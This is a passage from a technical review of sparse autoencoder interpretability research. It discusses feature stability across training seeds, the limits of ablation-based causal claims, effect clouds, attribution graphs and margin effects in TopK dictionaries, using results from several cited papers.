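| Editing one attribute without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If a largely random dictionary does this well, a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues limit their conclusion to the tests and don't claim that trained SAEs learn nothing.

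The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds, because its directions can still learn a good deal. In thousands of dimensions, a random starting point is nearly perpendicular to any given concept, so a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to about 0.6 to that concept. Two such directions from different seeds would have a similarity of only about 0.36 to each other, even if both moved as far as they could towards the same concept. They would fail the 0.7 test, so soft-frozen learning of this kind can't account for the stable features in GPT-2.

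Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time. When some concepts were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the concepts, nearly all common ones. This is consistent with Peng and colleagues' claim that dictionaries recover the most common concepts first, and it shows that an SAE can miss most of the rarer concepts while still reconstructing activations well.

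TopK was the exception, recovering 43% of the concepts in the artificial data. When all concepts were equally common, it recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200. On real GPT-2 activations, however, TopK's features reappeared almost as reliably as BatchTopK's, and both sets reappeared less reliably than ReLU's.

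## Removing the same feature in different contexts

Even a feature that reappears in every training run may not support a simple causal explanation. Suppose an analyst claims that concept A causes output Y through feature f. For example, a French city in the prompt (A) might make the model write "French" (Y) through a feature labelled "France" (f). The claim is true only if A makes f fire and changing f changes Y. The change in Y must also come from the information f carries about A, not from anything else f carries.

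Analysts usually support the first condition with a description of the passages that activate the feature, and the second with ablation. The third often goes untested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe such gaps using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs:

- Association: does f tend to fire when A is present?
- Intervention: does changing f change Y, on average, over a set of prompts?
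- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, would Y have been different if f had been?

Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. The count depends on how strongly one interprets words such as "encodes". They attribute the problem more to loose terminology than to unreliable findings.

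A mixed feature can break the third condition by firing for unrelated concepts or by writing a direction that contains several concepts.

### Firing for unrelated concepts

Take the earlier example of a feature that fires on both "Socrates" and "Los Angeles". Let $p_k$ be the share of its firings that involve concept $k$, and let $\mu_k$ be the average change in the logit of Y when someone ablates the feature in those contexts. The average over all contexts is then

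$$\bar\mu = \sum_k p_k\, \mu_k$$

As a made-up example, suppose ablation raises Y's logit by 2 in the 70% of contexts that mention Socrates and lowers it by 3 in the 30% that mention Los Angeles. The feature then strongly suppresses Y in the Socrates contexts and strongly promotes it in the Los Angeles contexts, but the average effect of ablation is $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 3 = +0.5$, which makes the feature look like it only slightly suppresses Y.

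A larger sample with the same mix only makes the misleading average more precise. With 10,000 contexts, its standard error would be about 0.02. Changing the mix, however, can change even the sign:

| Share of test contexts about Socrates | Average effect of ablation |
|---|---|
| 100% | +2.0 |
| 70% | +0.5 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 50% | −0.5 |

An analyst who had labelled the feature "Socrates" would probably write test prompts about Socrates. The effect would then be +2 every time, and the analyst would have no evidence that the feature is also related to Los Angeles.

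Researchers noticed this problem in single neurons before sparse autoencoders became popular. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early transformer from Google. The neuron seemed to encode a different concept in each of several datasets. The paper therefore distinguishes directions that match a concept within one dataset from directions that match it everywhere.

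*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) ablated features that its method classed as meaningful, each on the one prompt that activated it most strongly. The controls were other features that fired on the same prompt and wrote vectors of nearly the same length. Across 16 sets of comparisons, the meaningful feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs. These comparisons measured the effect on the token that the meaningful feature promotes most, which favours that feature, but its effect on the full output distribution was also much larger. These features clearly matter on the prompts that activate them most strongly, but testing each feature on only one prompt can't show whether it also represents a second concept.

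### Writing several concepts at once

Now suppose that f fires only when A is present, but writes a direction that also contains concept B:

$$d = \alpha\, a + \beta\, b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the directions for the two concepts. Absorption produces features like this, such as a "snake" feature that also writes "starts with S". If f fires at strength $z$, ablating it subtracts $z\alpha\, a + z\beta\, b$. If each unit of $a$ raises the logit of Y by $g_a$ and each unit of $b$ raises it by $g_b$, the logit changes by roughly

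$$-z\,(\alpha\, g_a + \beta\, g_b)$$

Again with made-up numbers, let $z = 5$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.6$. If Y depends only on B, with $g_a = 0$ and $g_b = 1$, ablation lowers the logit by 3, and the analyst would attribute the drop to A even though A had no effect on Y. If instead $g_a = 0.75$ and $g_b = -1$, the two parts cancel and ablation has no effect, even though A affects Y considerably.

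To detect this fault, the analyst has to measure outputs that depend on B but not on A, and check whether removing the feature changes them too. Testing more varied contexts won't expose it, because the feature writes the same mixture every time it fires.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025). They generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained SAEs on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features responded to only one of the four concepts, so they looked well separated by the usual standards, although each concept was typically spread over about ten features.

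The researchers then strongly amplified the best feature for each concept and used probes at the last layer to see which concepts changed. They scored selectivity as the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in the others. Selectivity averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the SAE and the model, so the combined side effects were larger than the intended effect. Each side effect could still be smaller than the intended one, because the total covers several concepts.

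Amplifying two features together produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features don't explain the side effects. But the amplification set each feature to five times its highest normal activation, which may cause changes that never occur in ordinary use. The experiment also can't show whether a feature's direction mixes concepts or represents one concept that later layers turn into several changes.

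### Isolating one attribute

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether an edit can change one fact about something and leave the others alone. For example, it takes the features that supposedly encode a city's continent and replaces their values for Paris with their values for Tokyo. The model should then complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The cause score is the share of intended changes that succeed, the isolation score is the share of other facts that stay the same, and the final score is the average of the two.

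In Llama2-7B, SAE features scored 48.6% on names outside the training set. An edit that did nothing would score about 50%, because it would get full marks for isolation and none for cause. The best method, a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), scored 60.1%. DAS learns directions from examples of the desired edits, so it receives far more guidance than an SAE does.

Better feature selection doesn't close the gap. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) trained a mask to find the best set of features for changing a city's country but not its continent, or the reverse. Ordinary neurons and the best of four SAEs both scored about 70%, while DAS scored about 95%. Mueller and colleagues also found in MIB that SAE features were no better than neurons for this kind of task.

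Even 70% may not be a good result here. When the mask selected neurons in an early layer to change the continent, the model gave the intended continent 48% of the time. If about 48% of the city pairs share a continent, the model would have done as well without the intervention.

A failure on RAVEL may come from the model rather than the features, if the model itself doesn't keep the two facts separate. Huang and colleagues found that every supervised method they tried had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. This can't explain a failure to separate country from continent in GPT-2 small, because DAS did separate them.

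### Input features and output features

A feature's label can also correctly describe the text that activates the feature but misdescribe its effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the feature's direction would promote most if the model converted it straight to logits.

- The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are among those 20.
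- The output score measures how much amplifying the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", promotes those tokens in the model's actual output.

They scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third this reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

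One layer-8 feature responds to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair.

A feature with a low output score can still have an effect. Later layers may use the "primary" feature to identify the word the model has just read and predict what follows. But someone who labelled the feature from the text that activates it, and expected it to produce that text, would be wrong about its effect.

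Arad and colleagues report that choosing features by output score makes steering two to three times as effective. Part of that gain comes from comparing their results with an earlier study's lower scores. In their own runs, the score on one benchmark rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another, or by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2.

### A cloud of effects

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many prompts and studied the whole set of effects instead of the average. They call this set the feature's effect cloud.

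Their baseline is the SAE's reconstruction, not the model's original activation. Suppose that swapping in the reconstruction lowers a logit by 0.4, and that removing a feature from it lowers the logit by another 0.1. Comparing the result with the original model would give an effect of 0.5, most of which is reconstruction error. Hoang and colleagues therefore run the rest of the model twice, on the full reconstruction $\bar h$ and on the reconstruction without feature $j$, written $\hat h_{-j}$. In context $c$, the effect is

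$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi^{(c)}(\hat h_{-j}) - \phi^{(c)}(\bar h)$$

where $\phi^{(c)}$ is the rest of the model, up to the logits. The result is a list of changes, one for each token in the vocabulary. At the layer where the SAE sits, removing a feature always subtracts the same direction, only more or less of it. If the logits change in different directions in different contexts, the later layers must be responsible.

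To compare directions, Hoang and colleagues scale every effect to length 1, which gives a vector $v_i$ for each of $n$ contexts, and take the average similarity between pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

They use this and related measures to sort the clouds into classes:

- In a ray, the effects point the same way in nearly every context, with $C$ of at least 0.8.
- In an axis, they lie along one line but point in opposite directions in different contexts.
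- In a mixture, they form several clusters, each with its own direction.
- In a low-dimensional cloud, they vary within a few dimensions, usually at most eight.
- In a diffuse cloud, they spread over many dimensions.
- An undefined cloud doesn't fit any class.

The made-up Socrates feature would be an axis if it pushed the same tokens up in one kind of context and down in the other, and a mixture if it affected unrelated tokens.

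### Value-like and pointer-like features

The experiment compares two roles a feature can have, named after programming terms. In programming, a value is stored data, and a pointer indicates where to find the data. A value-like feature carries fixed information, such as a fact about Paris. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, and the prompt determines what the operation acts on.

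Hoang and colleagues used five tasks in Gemma-2-2B:

| Task | What the model has to do | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | Find an earlier copy of a random word sequence and output the word that followed it | Pointer-like |
| Word Content | Output the label that the prompt assigns to certain trigger words | Pointer-like |
| PrOntoQA | Complete a rule about invented words, such as "Every storpist is a" | Pointer-like |
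| Token Translation | Translate a word, following the examples in the prompt | Mixed |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | Value-like |

They tested three SAEs on layer 12 (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka), each with about 65,000 features. For the first four tasks, they looked for features that fire at the end of at least 90% of prompts, regardless of wording, and found between 4 and 78 for each combination of task and SAE. For RAVEL, they trained a mask like Chaudhary and Geiger's, which selected 12,900 features from the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of the dictionary. Even a good RAVEL score may therefore reflect a very large set of features rather than a single "country" feature.

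The features from the first four tasks matter as groups. Removing nine TopK features lowered accuracy on Word Content from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active control features left it at 93.6% on average. Accuracy fell more than in the controls for every combination of task and SAE, although the difference was small for copying with the ReLU SAE (95.7%, compared with 98.3% in the controls).

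The effect clouds were much less orderly:

| Class | First four tasks, all SAEs (239 features) | RAVEL, ReLU (7,715) | RAVEL, TopK (1,167) | RAVEL, Matryoshka (1,750) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Axis | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Mixture | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Low-dimensional | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Diffuse | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| Undefined | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |

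The table leaves out the 45% of RAVEL features that had fewer than eight usable contexts. (The 239 count a feature once for each task it appears in.)

Rays are rare everywhere, so removing a feature in different contexts seldom changes the logits in the same direction. Hoang and colleagues conclude that pointer-like effects are mostly diffuse and that value-like effects have more structure. The first conclusion is based on the one-third of features that fit any class.

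The second may be partly an artefact of sample size. Eight effects can't span more than eight dimensions, so a feature with eight contexts could count as low-dimensional even if its effects had nothing in common. The features from the first four tasks fire on nearly every prompt and should usually reach the maximum of 64 contexts, but many RAVEL features probably had far fewer.

A feature can also fall outside the ray class and still have a reliable effect on the output of interest. Suppose removing a feature always lowers the logit of "France" by 1, but also changes the logits of other tokens by a vector of length 1 that points in a different direction each time. The similarity between two such effects would be about 0.5, well below the threshold.

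### Varying effects and mixed concepts

A varying effect is weak evidence that a feature mixes concepts, because some features that don't mix concepts should also have varying effects. If a feature helps the model copy a word, removing it should make "apple" less likely when the word is "apple" and "car" less likely when it is "car". This could happen, for example, if a later attention head uses the feature to find the right word. The same change in layer 12 would then make the head miss a different word in each prompt.

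The reverse is also possible. A feature that always writes A and B together could affect the logits identically in every context, and so form a perfect ray. Consistency and monosemanticity are therefore separate properties:

| | Similar effect everywhere | Effect depends on the context |
|---|---|---|
| One concept or function | A feature that always promotes "France" | A feature that supports copying |
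| Several concepts | A feature that always writes both A and B | A feature for "Socrates" and "Los Angeles" |

To tell a copying feature from a mixed one, researchers can measure the feature's effect on the correct word for each prompt instead of on one fixed word. The accuracy tests above do this for groups of features, and the groups had a clear effect even though the clouds for individual features did not show one. The same test on single features would show whether each one consistently contributes to the correct answer.

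The clouds also provide little evidence about whether features mix unrelated concepts, because each cloud comes from a single task. If a feature fired on French cities and on pieces of program code, the RAVEL prompts would include only the cities. The small number of axes and mixtures therefore doesn't mean that few features mix concepts.

### Four claims about a feature

Different experiments support different claims about a feature, and the claims generally become harder to establish from top to bottom:

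| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| f detects A | On new text, f fires where A is present and stays silent where it isn't |
| f matters for Y | Ablating f changes Y more than ablating similar features does, with the same reconstruction error on both sides of each comparison |
| f has a consistent effect on Y | The effect has a similar size and the same sign across varied contexts, and the study reports the spread as well as the average |
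| f represents only A | A random sample of all the places where f fires contains no second concept, and changing f leaves outputs that depend on other concepts alone |

Descriptions based on activating text can support only the first claim. Cho and colleagues' ablations of single-word features support the second, because deleting one significantly lowered its word's logit in most of the layer conditions they tested. For a pointer-like feature, Y in the third claim should be the right answer to each prompt. Such a feature can have a single function and still fail the test if Y is the same word for every prompt.

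The last claim is the hardest to verify because it requires showing that something is absent. If 300 randomly chosen firings all fit the label, an analyst can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than 1% of firings. Passages with the strongest activations don't support the same conclusion, because a second concept may activate the feature only weakly. Checking that the feature writes nothing else is even harder, because a test like RAVEL covers only the concepts that someone thought to include.

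## Graphs built from sparse autoencoder features

The ablations in the previous section test features one at a time or in groups. A feature graph connects many features, with an edge wherever one affects another, to explain how a model gets from the prompt to its answer. To draw one, an analyst has to decide which features count as firing, which edges to keep and which features to treat as a single unit, and each choice changes the circuit boundary.

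### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. Because an SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly, they wrote each activation as

$$h = \sum_i z_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ fires, $d_i$ is the direction it writes, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the SAE misses. Each feature becomes a node in the graph. Each $\varepsilon$ also becomes a node, called an error node, so the graph still adds up to the original model. In Pythia-70M, the errors made up 1 to 15% of the variance.

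They estimated the effect of replacing each node's value with its value on a corrupted prompt, for example "The teachers" instead of "The teacher". Like EAP-IG, the estimate averages gradients between the two inputs. A node stays in the circuit if its average effect exceeds one threshold, and an edge stays if its effect exceeds another.

On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half. Marks and colleagues concede that this comparison is unfair, because each error node counts as one node but contains a vector of 512 numbers. Without the residual stream's error nodes, the feature circuits performed much worse at any size, so some of the recovered performance passes through nodes that nobody can interpret. Ablating a few nodes from the circuit destroyed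 the model's performance even with every error node left in place, which is better evidence for the features.

The circuit they explained in detail is smaller than their best ones. It handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". To keep the labelling manageable, they raised the node threshold until 86 nodes were left. In their account, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the clause boundary and help carry the subject's number to the verb. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.21, so the explanation covers about a fifth of the behaviour. The score applies only from layer 2 onwards, because earlier layers mostly handle specific words that may not recur in the test prompts.

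An incomplete circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person read the labels of the features in the classifier's circuit and removed the features that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the group with the worst results, such as male nurses, rose from 24% to 76%. The labels were good enough for this edit, but the edit tested a group of features and not the individual edges between them.

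### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built graphs for single prompts in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input instead of reconstructing one activation. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Substituting these features for all the MLP blocks gives a replacement model.

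Their largest replacement model for an 18-layer transformer predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence. Because small reconstruction errors add up across layers, they instead trace a local replacement model built for each prompt. This model adds back the missing part of every MLP output and fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt.

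The local model matches the original exactly on that prompt because the corrections force it to. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn that the match doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism. They compare the local model to an approximation of a curve near a single point, which can be perfect at that point and poor further away.

With attention and normalisation fixed, the contribution of one node $s$ to the raw score of a later feature $t$ is simply

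$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $z_s$ is how strongly $s$ fires and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them. Suppose a feature receives 0.6 from one feature, 0.5 from another and −0.2 from an error node. Its raw score is 0.9. If its threshold is 0.8, it fires, but without the first contribution its score would be 0.3 and it would be silent. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph can't explain where their contributions come from.

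One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for writing that word's first letter in the right position, and these promote features for writing "DAG".

### Pruning and grouping

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it. Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output along every path. To compute this, they make all edge weights positive or drop the negative ones, then scale the inputs to each node to add up to 1. If they make the weights positive, contributions of +3 and −3 to the same feature both count as influential, although they cancel out.

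For another acronym prompt, the graph's size depended heavily on the pruning threshold:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

In *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for drawing these graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) let users choose how much node influence and edge influence to keep. Moving from a threshold of 0.95 to the default removes three-quarters of the graph's nodes. Completeness is roughly the share of the inputs to important nodes that the graph accounts for, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

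Analysts then combine features by hand into groups called supernodes. For example, Ameisen and colleagues treat three features that fire on "Digital" in different spellings and contexts as one, because only the initial D matters for the acronym. They tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. Depending on the analysis, they group features that fire in similar contexts or features with similar edges.

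Some groups include polysemantic features. In the graph for a prompt asking which sport Michael Jordan plays, the "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues include such features if they share something relevant to the prompt with the rest of the group. This is reasonable for a single prompt, because "synergy" doesn't appear in it and can't cause the feature to fire. But the feature might still write information about its other concept.

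Feature labels can be misleading even when a behaviour is simple. In a graph for adding 36 and 59, one feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The researchers first thought, based on ordinary text examples, that it represented any sum ending in 5. They corrected the label only after plotting the feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

Grouping also makes graphs hard to compare across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that fired on all twelve. A group labelled "say during" would therefore contain different features on different prompts. Features became less general as the dictionaries grew. Li and Subramani found similar variation in their feature circuits.

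### Features near the cutoff

The graph leaves out features that almost fire, even before pruning removes some of the features that fire. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied what happens when an intervention makes one of these almost-firing features fire. The experiments used TopK SAEs, in which only the $k$ features with the highest positive scores fire.

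A feature's margin is how far its own raw score would have to move, with all other scores held fixed, before it started or stopped firing. If $a_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and $\theta_k$ is the $k$-th largest score, the margin is

$$\mu_j = \begin{cases} a_j - \max(\theta_{k+1}, 0) & \text{if } j \text{ fires} \\ a_j - \max(\theta_k, 0) & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

As an invented example, take four features with $k = 2$, and suppose that ablating a feature in the layer before changes their scores slightly:

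| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 5.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Margin | 3.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| Activation before | 5.0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score after | 4.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Activation after | 4.9 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Standard graph's prediction | 4.9 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

No score moves by more than 0.1, yet B's activation drops from 2.1 to zero and C's rises from zero to 2.1. The standard graph misses this swap because it adds the predicted changes only to features that were already firing. Li proposes a margin graph, which adds the predicted changes to every score and then picks the top $k$ again. In this example, it would predict all four activations correctly.

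Such changes are common. Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair on neighbouring layers of a small Pythia model. Setting one feature to zero changed which features fired at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases, and reducing it by a tenth changed them in 19 to 25%. When zeroing a feature changed which features fired, those that started or stopped firing accounted for 73 to 84% of the total squared change in activations.

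To compare the two graphs, Li divided the size of each prediction's error by the size of the true change, so that predicting no change scores 1. For layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the median error after zeroing a feature was 0.739 for the standard graph and 0.121 for the margin graph. The margin graph also did better on the other four pairs of layers.

A control shows that the improvement comes mostly from letting features compete again. The control predicts every feature's new score but compares it with the old cutoff, so features don't compete again. Across three intervention strengths, its median error on the same pair was 0.516, compared with 0.564 for the standard graph and 0.033 for the margin graph.

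The advantage shrinks when several features change at once, as they do when an analyst intervenes on a supernode. With all 16 active features set to zero, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. Rerunning the affected part of the model gives the exact answer and was faster on a graphics processor, taking 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions instead of 10.3. Li recommends this when someone needs only the new activations.

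### Accurate features and inaccurate outputs

One would expect better predictions of the features to give better predictions of the model's output. Li tested this on agreement prompts such as "The teacher near the cars". For each intervention, Li inserted the predicted layer-4 features into Pythia-70M, let the model finish, and compared the change in the logit difference between the two verb forms with the true change. These are the results for 4,893 interventions with a true effect of at least 0.034:

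| Features inserted at layer 4 | Average error (logits) |
|---|---|
| Standard graph's prediction | 0.146 |
| Standard graph's prediction plus random new features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact new activations | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's prediction | 0.285 |

The margin graph did worst, but even the exact activations did worse than predicting no change, so inaccurate feature predictions can't be the main cause. Li traces the problem to the reconstruction error, which the test holds at its pre-intervention value.

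The four-feature example shows why this matters. Suppose that the features write perpendicular directions of length 1 and that each score is the true amount of that direction in the model's activation. Before the intervention, the SAE reconstructs A and B and leaves 2.0 of C and 0.5 of D in its error. Afterwards it reconstructs A and C, so B moves into the error. An analyst who inserts the new features but keeps the old error counts C twice and loses B:

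| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's true activation after | 4.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Standard prediction plus old error | 4.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Exact features plus old error | 4.9 | 0 | 4.1 | 0.5 |

The standard graph gets the features wrong but comes within 0.1 of the true activation. In the public TopK SAEs, the features that started or stopped firing contributed a change that was, at the median, 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's whole activation change. The change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. When Li inserted the exact features together with the updated error, the output matched the true result almost perfectly.

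So a graph can correctly show that feature B stopped firing and C started even though the model's activation hardly changed. The swap is real in the SAE, but someone studying the model could easily mistake it for a large change in what the model represents. Li leaves open whether better predictions of the features would lead to more faithful circuits.

### ReLU, JumpReLU and the scope of the result

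ReLU features turn on and off gradually. When a ReLU feature's score rises from −0.01 to 0.02, its activation rises from zero to 0.02, whereas a TopK feature that enters jumps from zero to about the cutoff. In the one ReLU pair that Li tested, zeroing a feature still made some other feature start or stop firing in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the squared change. The standard graph's median error was just 0.075. The ReLU and TopK SAEs also differed in their training data and software, although the jump follows from the TopK rule itself.

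The transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU. When a feature crosses its threshold, its activation jumps, as in TopK, but it doesn't push another feature out. Li defines the margin for JumpReLU as the score minus the threshold but ran no experiments with it, so the 74 to 89% figures may not apply to these transcoders.

The experiments also cover only SAEs on neighbouring layers, in models of 70 and 160 million parameters, with changes at a single token position. Anthropic's graphs keep the residual stream itself between layers and use features only for the MLP outputs, so less of the computation depends on how well the features reconstruct an activation.

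### Transferring a graph between seeds

Many individual features don't reappear when an SAE is retrained, so a graph built from them may not either. Li trained SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M from six random seeds, with 16,384 features per layer and 32 active at a time, and tried to rebuild each seed's graph from another's.

Matching features one to one reproduced 22% of the graph, measured by the squared size of its edge weights. Writing each feature as a combination of up to 32 features from the other seed reproduced 57%. Random combinations of the same size reproduced almost nothing, so the correspondence is real. Only 20% of the layer-3 feature directions had a single close match. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' proposal that different runs divide the same region along different axes.

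These figures cover every feature, whether or not it fires. An analyst would see only the part of the graph between features active in the first seed. The combinations reproduced 85% of that part when they could use all of the second seed's features, but 47% when they could use only its active features. Much of the first graph thus corresponds to features that the second SAE has learned but that are inactive at that position.

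Many of these features are close to the cutoff. Adding back the tenth of inactive features nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. But a tenth is about 1,600 features per layer, 50 times the number that fire, so including them would make the graphs much harder to read, though easier to translate.

### Comparing the graph with the model

To test whether a graph describes the original model, researchers change a feature in that model and check whether later features respond as the graph predicts. In the addition example, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for the final 6 in 36. Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit but left the tens digit unchanged. Features for the approximate size of the sum barely changed, which supports the graph's separate paths for size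 and last digit. When they reversed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92.

In broader tests across pairs of features, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating it in the model. This is the best evidence that the graphs contain information about which features affect which, and it doesn't depend on a few well-chosen examples.

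Li's 2026 output test adds some evidence for a different kind of graph. The standard graph predicts part of an intervention's effect on the output, with an average error of 0.146, which is 38% lower than the error from predicting no change. That error is still more than half the average effect. The patching test in *CIRCUS*, described earlier, supports the choice of features in that paper's graphs but doesn't test each edge.

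The main evidence that the local replacement model doesn't closely match the original comes from longer paths. One layer after a change, the two models responded in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Even with the best possible scaling, that leaves about 36% of the squared change unexplained. The discrepancies grew over later layers, and the local replacement model got the sizes of the effects badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the fixed normalisation factors. The error nodes may also contribute, because they stay fixed in the local model but can change in the original.

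Li found a similar failure over two layers of Pythia-70M. Predictions that passed through the middle layer's features had median errors of 0.88 for the standard graph and 1.00 for the margin graph. Predictions that stayed in the residual stream until the final layer had an error of 0.05. Passing through the features discards the change in the reconstruction error, which the next layer also needs.

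Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their case studies are weaker tests than they may seem. They usually changed whole supernodes, checked only the general direction of the effect, and reported the range of layers where the intervention worked best. They also held attention patterns fixed, so the tests could not reveal effects that depend on where the model attends.

That omission can remove the main part of the explanation. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph links the answer "B" to a feature that fires on the correct option. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because attention determines which option the model copies.

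Cross-layer features can also hide steps the model may take. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph compresses the Copenhagen features into layer 1, which makes it shorter and easier to read. But if the original model uses the longer chain, the shorter graph shows the wrong mechanism.

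Larger dictionaries don't necessarily solve these problems. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries reconstructed the model's activations better and had more interpretable features, but increased the errors in the size of intervention effects.
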